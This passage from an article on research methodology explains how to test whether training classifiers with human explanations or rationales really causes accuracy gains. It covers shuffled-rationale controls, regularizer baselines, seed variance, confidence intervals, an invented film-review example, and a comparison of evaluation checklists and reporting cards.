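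For the third claim, Stumpf and colleagues distinguish self-reported from observed understanding. Researchers can measure the first by asking people whether they think they understand the model, and the second by testing whether they can say what it will do next, what it would do in a similar case, or what would change its output. Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring both, because the difference shows whether people are overconfident. They also advise analyzing the answers to each question separately, since a total score can hide that people understood one part of a system and misunderstood another. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) likewise considers tests of people's mental models less subjective than satisfaction ratings and easier to compare across studies.

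Empty explanations like those in the chess experiment by Shymanski and colleagues can serve the same purpose in studies with people as shuffled rationales do in training.

### What to report with an accuracy gain

Accuracy figures can be enough to show that a model is better. Papers usually also claim that the explanations caused the improvement, and readers need more information to judge that claim. Some of the recommendations below come from published work, and others are inferences from the experiments on why accuracy improved.

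Researchers should report results for ordinary training, real explanations and control explanations. Shrestha and colleagues urge others to test new methods with experiments like their own. Stumpf and colleagues apply the same logic to people who use explanations to repair a model. In their proposed study, experts would correct a tumor classifier's outputs on 20 images, three of which it got wrong, and the researchers would retrain the classifier with the corrections. A gain after retraining would not show that the explanations helped, because the experts might have made the same corrections without them. The study therefore needs a group that receives no explanations. This suggests that a paper should also describe what information its control still contains.

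A plain regularizer, such as the penalty without cues that Shrestha and colleagues tried, is another useful baseline. We infer that it should be a standard comparison, because if a penalty without annotations does as well, the annotations are unnecessary. Researchers should tune it as carefully as the proposed method. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes how Melis and colleagues reexamined a series of published improvements in language modeling and found that the gains had come from better tuning of the training settings. When well tuned, a network design from 1997 outperformed the newer ones.

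All versions should learn from the same examples, because giving one version more data can make a loss in accuracy look like a gain. Shrestha and colleagues tested HINT and SCR on VQAv2, the dataset of questions about photographs without a shift in answers between training and testing. Both methods slightly improved accuracy when the researchers continued training on the whole training set, but accuracy fell steadily when they used only the questions that had human cues.

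Annotators who provide explanations could spend that time labeling more examples, so the accuracy gain from explanations should probably be compared with the gain from those extra labels. On one of Hase and Bansal's datasets, doubling the labeled data helped more than adding explanations. A paper can report how long annotators took per example and how accurate the model becomes if they spend that time labeling additional examples instead.

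Shrestha and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy on the training data as well as the test data. They argue that a model that bases its answers on the photograph should not need to lose much training accuracy to do well on the test. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* treats a similar loss more leniently, because the loss can mean that the model has stopped using a shortcut. Since both explanations are possible, a fall in training accuracy is a reason to look further but doesn't establish why the test result improved. Papers can show the trade-off by reporting accuracy both on data like the training set and on data where the shortcut no longer works.

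Accuracy also varies between training runs, because each run starts from a different random number, called a seed. Shrestha and colleagues averaged five runs for each version, and *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports medians across seeds, but an average or median alone doesn't show how much the runs differed. The significance tests by Shrestha and colleagues don't show this either. The researchers averaged the results for each group of test questions over the five runs before comparing versions, so the tests mainly reflect which questions were in the test set. Training with real explanations and training with control explanations can each differ significantly from ordinary training even when the difference between the two is close to zero, so the most useful figure is probably a confidence interval for that difference.

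The choice of the weight λ gives researchers another way to obtain a favorable result by chance. Readers need to know how researchers chose it, and *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports this. It would probably be better still to choose λ on separate validation data and to try as many values for the control as for the real rationales. Tuning λ for the real rationales and then reusing it for the shuffled ones puts the control at a disadvantage.

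If the paper also claims that explanations became more faithful, researchers need a measure they did not train on. Nauta and colleagues see great promise in adding measures of explanation quality to the training objective, but those measures are then no longer independent evidence. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* used a separate removal test. Training can affect such tests too, so it would be worth adding a second one that works differently, such as changing the suspected shortcut.

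### A worked example

Suppose researchers train a classifier to decide whether film reviews are positive. People have highlighted the words that justify each label, and the training procedure rewards the classifier for giving these words high scores. In the control, each review receives the pattern of highlights from another review, so the highlighted words are mostly irrelevant. The researchers train each version five times and use the same five seeds for all three. These are invented accuracies in percent:

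| Seed | No rationales | Real rationales | Shuffled rationales | Real minus shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.6 | 83.7 | 83.9 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 81.3 | 84.5 | 83.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 81.1 | 83.6 | 83.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 80.8 | 84.1 | 83.2 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 81.2 | 84.1 | 83.8 | 0.3 |
| Average | 81.0 | 84.0 | 83.6 | 0.4 |

The total gain is 84.0 − 81.0 = 3.0 points. Shuffled rationales account for 83.6 − 81.0 = 2.6 of those points. The remaining 84.0 − 83.6 = 0.4 points, or 13% of the gain, are due to content, meaning the match between a review and its own highlights.

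The five differences in the last column have a standard deviation of 0.49. For five runs, the 95% confidence interval is

0.4 ± 2.78 × 0.49 / √5 = 0.4 ± 0.6

so the contribution of content could be anything from −0.2 to 1.0 points. The same calculation for the total gain gives 2.6 to 3.4 points. The data clearly show that the training procedure works, but they don't show whether the right highlights matter.

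The size of the test set adds more uncertainty. Suppose two classifiers, one trained on real rationales and one on shuffled rationales, are tested on 2,000 reviews, and for 6% of the reviews only one classifier is right. The standard error of their difference in accuracy is √(0.06 / 2000), or 0.55 points, which gives a margin of about 1.1 points either way. Reducing that margin to 0.4 points would take about 14,000 test reviews. A single run of each version can't establish a difference this small.

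The researchers could write:

> Training with highlighted words raised accuracy from 81.0% to 84.0% (95% interval for the gain over five runs: 2.6 to 3.4 points). Shuffled highlights raised it to 83.6%. The difference between real and shuffled highlights was 0.4 points (−0.2 to 1.0), so the experiment does not establish that people's choice of words to highlight matters.

They could not claim that the classifier had learned to focus on the words that matter, or that human reasons raised accuracy by three points. They also could not claim that the content of the highlights makes no difference, because the interval includes an effect of 1.0 points, a third of the gain.

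The other 2.6 points may come from regularization, but shuffled highlights also still reflect how many words people usually mark and where in a review they tend to mark them. Training with a plain regularizer, a penalty that uses no highlights, would help separate these explanations. If it also reached 83.5%, regularization would be a good explanation for most of the gain. If it reached only 81.5%, something about the highlights would seem to help even when they belong to another review. If the annotators could have labeled 2,000 more reviews in the time they spent highlighting, and training on those reviews reached 84.2%, labeling would have been a better use of their time.

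If shuffled rationales had reached only 81.2%, with similarly small variation, the rationales' content would account for 2.8 of the 3.0 points, and the researchers could make the stronger claim that accuracy improved because the highlights matched the reviews. They would still need a separate test to show that the classifier's explanations had become more faithful, because Viviano and colleagues found higher accuracy on X-rays without reliably better saliency maps. To claim that people understand the classifier better, they would need a study with participants.

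### A checklist, a card and advice on sources of gains

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a checklist of five questions. Does the paper define its goal precisely? Could an experiment refute its claims? Does it test faithfulness in a way that fits the goal, instead of presenting a picture as proof? Does it describe a real use, rather than vaguely stating that explanations increase trust? Does it test the method with people in that setting? If testing with people is impossible, they accept an automatic score that someone has shown to predict performance on the task.

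*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), written at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, proposes a card to accompany the explanations in such a device. The first part describes the explanation method, its intended users and task, its known failures and how it was validated. The second part reports consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. Measuring usefulness requires a study with medical professionals, which might compare their accuracy or speed on a task with and without the explanation. The card sets no passing scores, because the right thresholds depend on the application.

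Lipton and Steinhardt complain that papers across machine learning often combine several changes without showing which of them produced the improvement. They advise asking what worked and why, and they recommend error analysis, robustness checks and ablation studies, in which researchers remove one component at a time and measure the effect.

| What a paper should show | Checklist by Moshkovitz and colleagues | Card by Lago and colleagues | Advice by Lipton and Steinhardt |
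|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and intended users | Yes | Yes | Not specifically |
| Faithfulness of explanations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Benefit to people | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cases where the method fails | Not specifically | Yes | Through error analysis |
| Source of an accuracy gain | Only if the paper makes a testable claim about it | No | Yes |

Neither the checklist nor the card would be enough for the film-review example. The researchers could complete the card for the classifier's explanations without mentioning that shuffled rationales worked almost as well. A reviewer using the checklist would catch the problem only by noticing the claim about human reasons and asking which experiment could refute it.

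An ordinary ablation would not reveal the problem either. Removing the rationales lowers accuracy from 84.0% to 81.0%, so they seem to matter. Researchers have to keep the rationales and replace their content to discover that most of the gain remains. Lipton and Steinhardt themselves caution that ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method.

Another weakness of the card is the order of its tests. Lago and colleagues want developers to check consistency first, then plausibility, then fidelity, and to involve medical experts only after an explanation has passed all three, which saves the experts' time. But a saliency map that correctly shows a classifier relying on a hospital tag would fail on plausibility, and developers might discard it before finding out that it was faithful. Lago and colleagues recognize that a flawed classifier can make an explanation implausible,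 and they say developers should evaluate plausibility and fidelity independently. It would be safer to test fidelity before plausibility. Stumpf and colleagues also put technical tests before user studies, but they test fidelity and stability.

### Are the controls worth the cost?

Lipton and Steinhardt acknowledge that ablation studies may not always be worth waiting for, and give as an example the 2012 ImageNet paper that helped start the rise of deep learning. The paper combined several techniques without ablation studies, and later work showed that some of them were unnecessary. But the result was so important, and the experiments took so much computation at the time, that waiting might not have been worthwhile. Lipton and Steinhardt therefore offer their advice as strong heuristics and would rather see a good idea published without these experiments than not at all. They add that the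 extra work often takes only a few days.

Testing control explanations usually takes relatively little time and computing. In the film-review example, the control adds five training runs to the ten already needed, and a program can shuffle the highlights in seconds, far less time than people took to produce them. The extra runs are a real obstacle when each one takes weeks on many processors. Researchers can then test the control on a smaller model, though the maze experiments by Valmeekam and colleagues show that the results may not carry over to the larger one. Another option is to report the gain without running the control and say that its source is unknown.

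The other objection is that accuracy is valuable whatever its source. A hospital that wants fewer wrong diagnoses may not care why a classifier improved, as long as the test films resemble those of its own patients. This is a good reason to publish the gain and use the classifier, but knowing the source would still help the hospital if it has to decide whether to pay radiologists to outline thousands of lungs, or wants to know whether the improvement will last after it buys a new scanner.

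A paper can report the control and still be interesting. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that reviewers should prefer a paper with one simple idea that improves performance and two negative results to a paper that combines three ideas for the same improvement without ablations. They also praise the paper that introduced dropout, a widely used form of regularization, for keeping its speculative comparison with sexual reproduction in a section labeled "Motivation". Researchers who began with the idea that a classifier should learn from human reasons can also present that idea as motivation. If shuffled reasons work almost as well, they may have found a method that needs no annotators, as Shrestha and colleagues did with their penalty.
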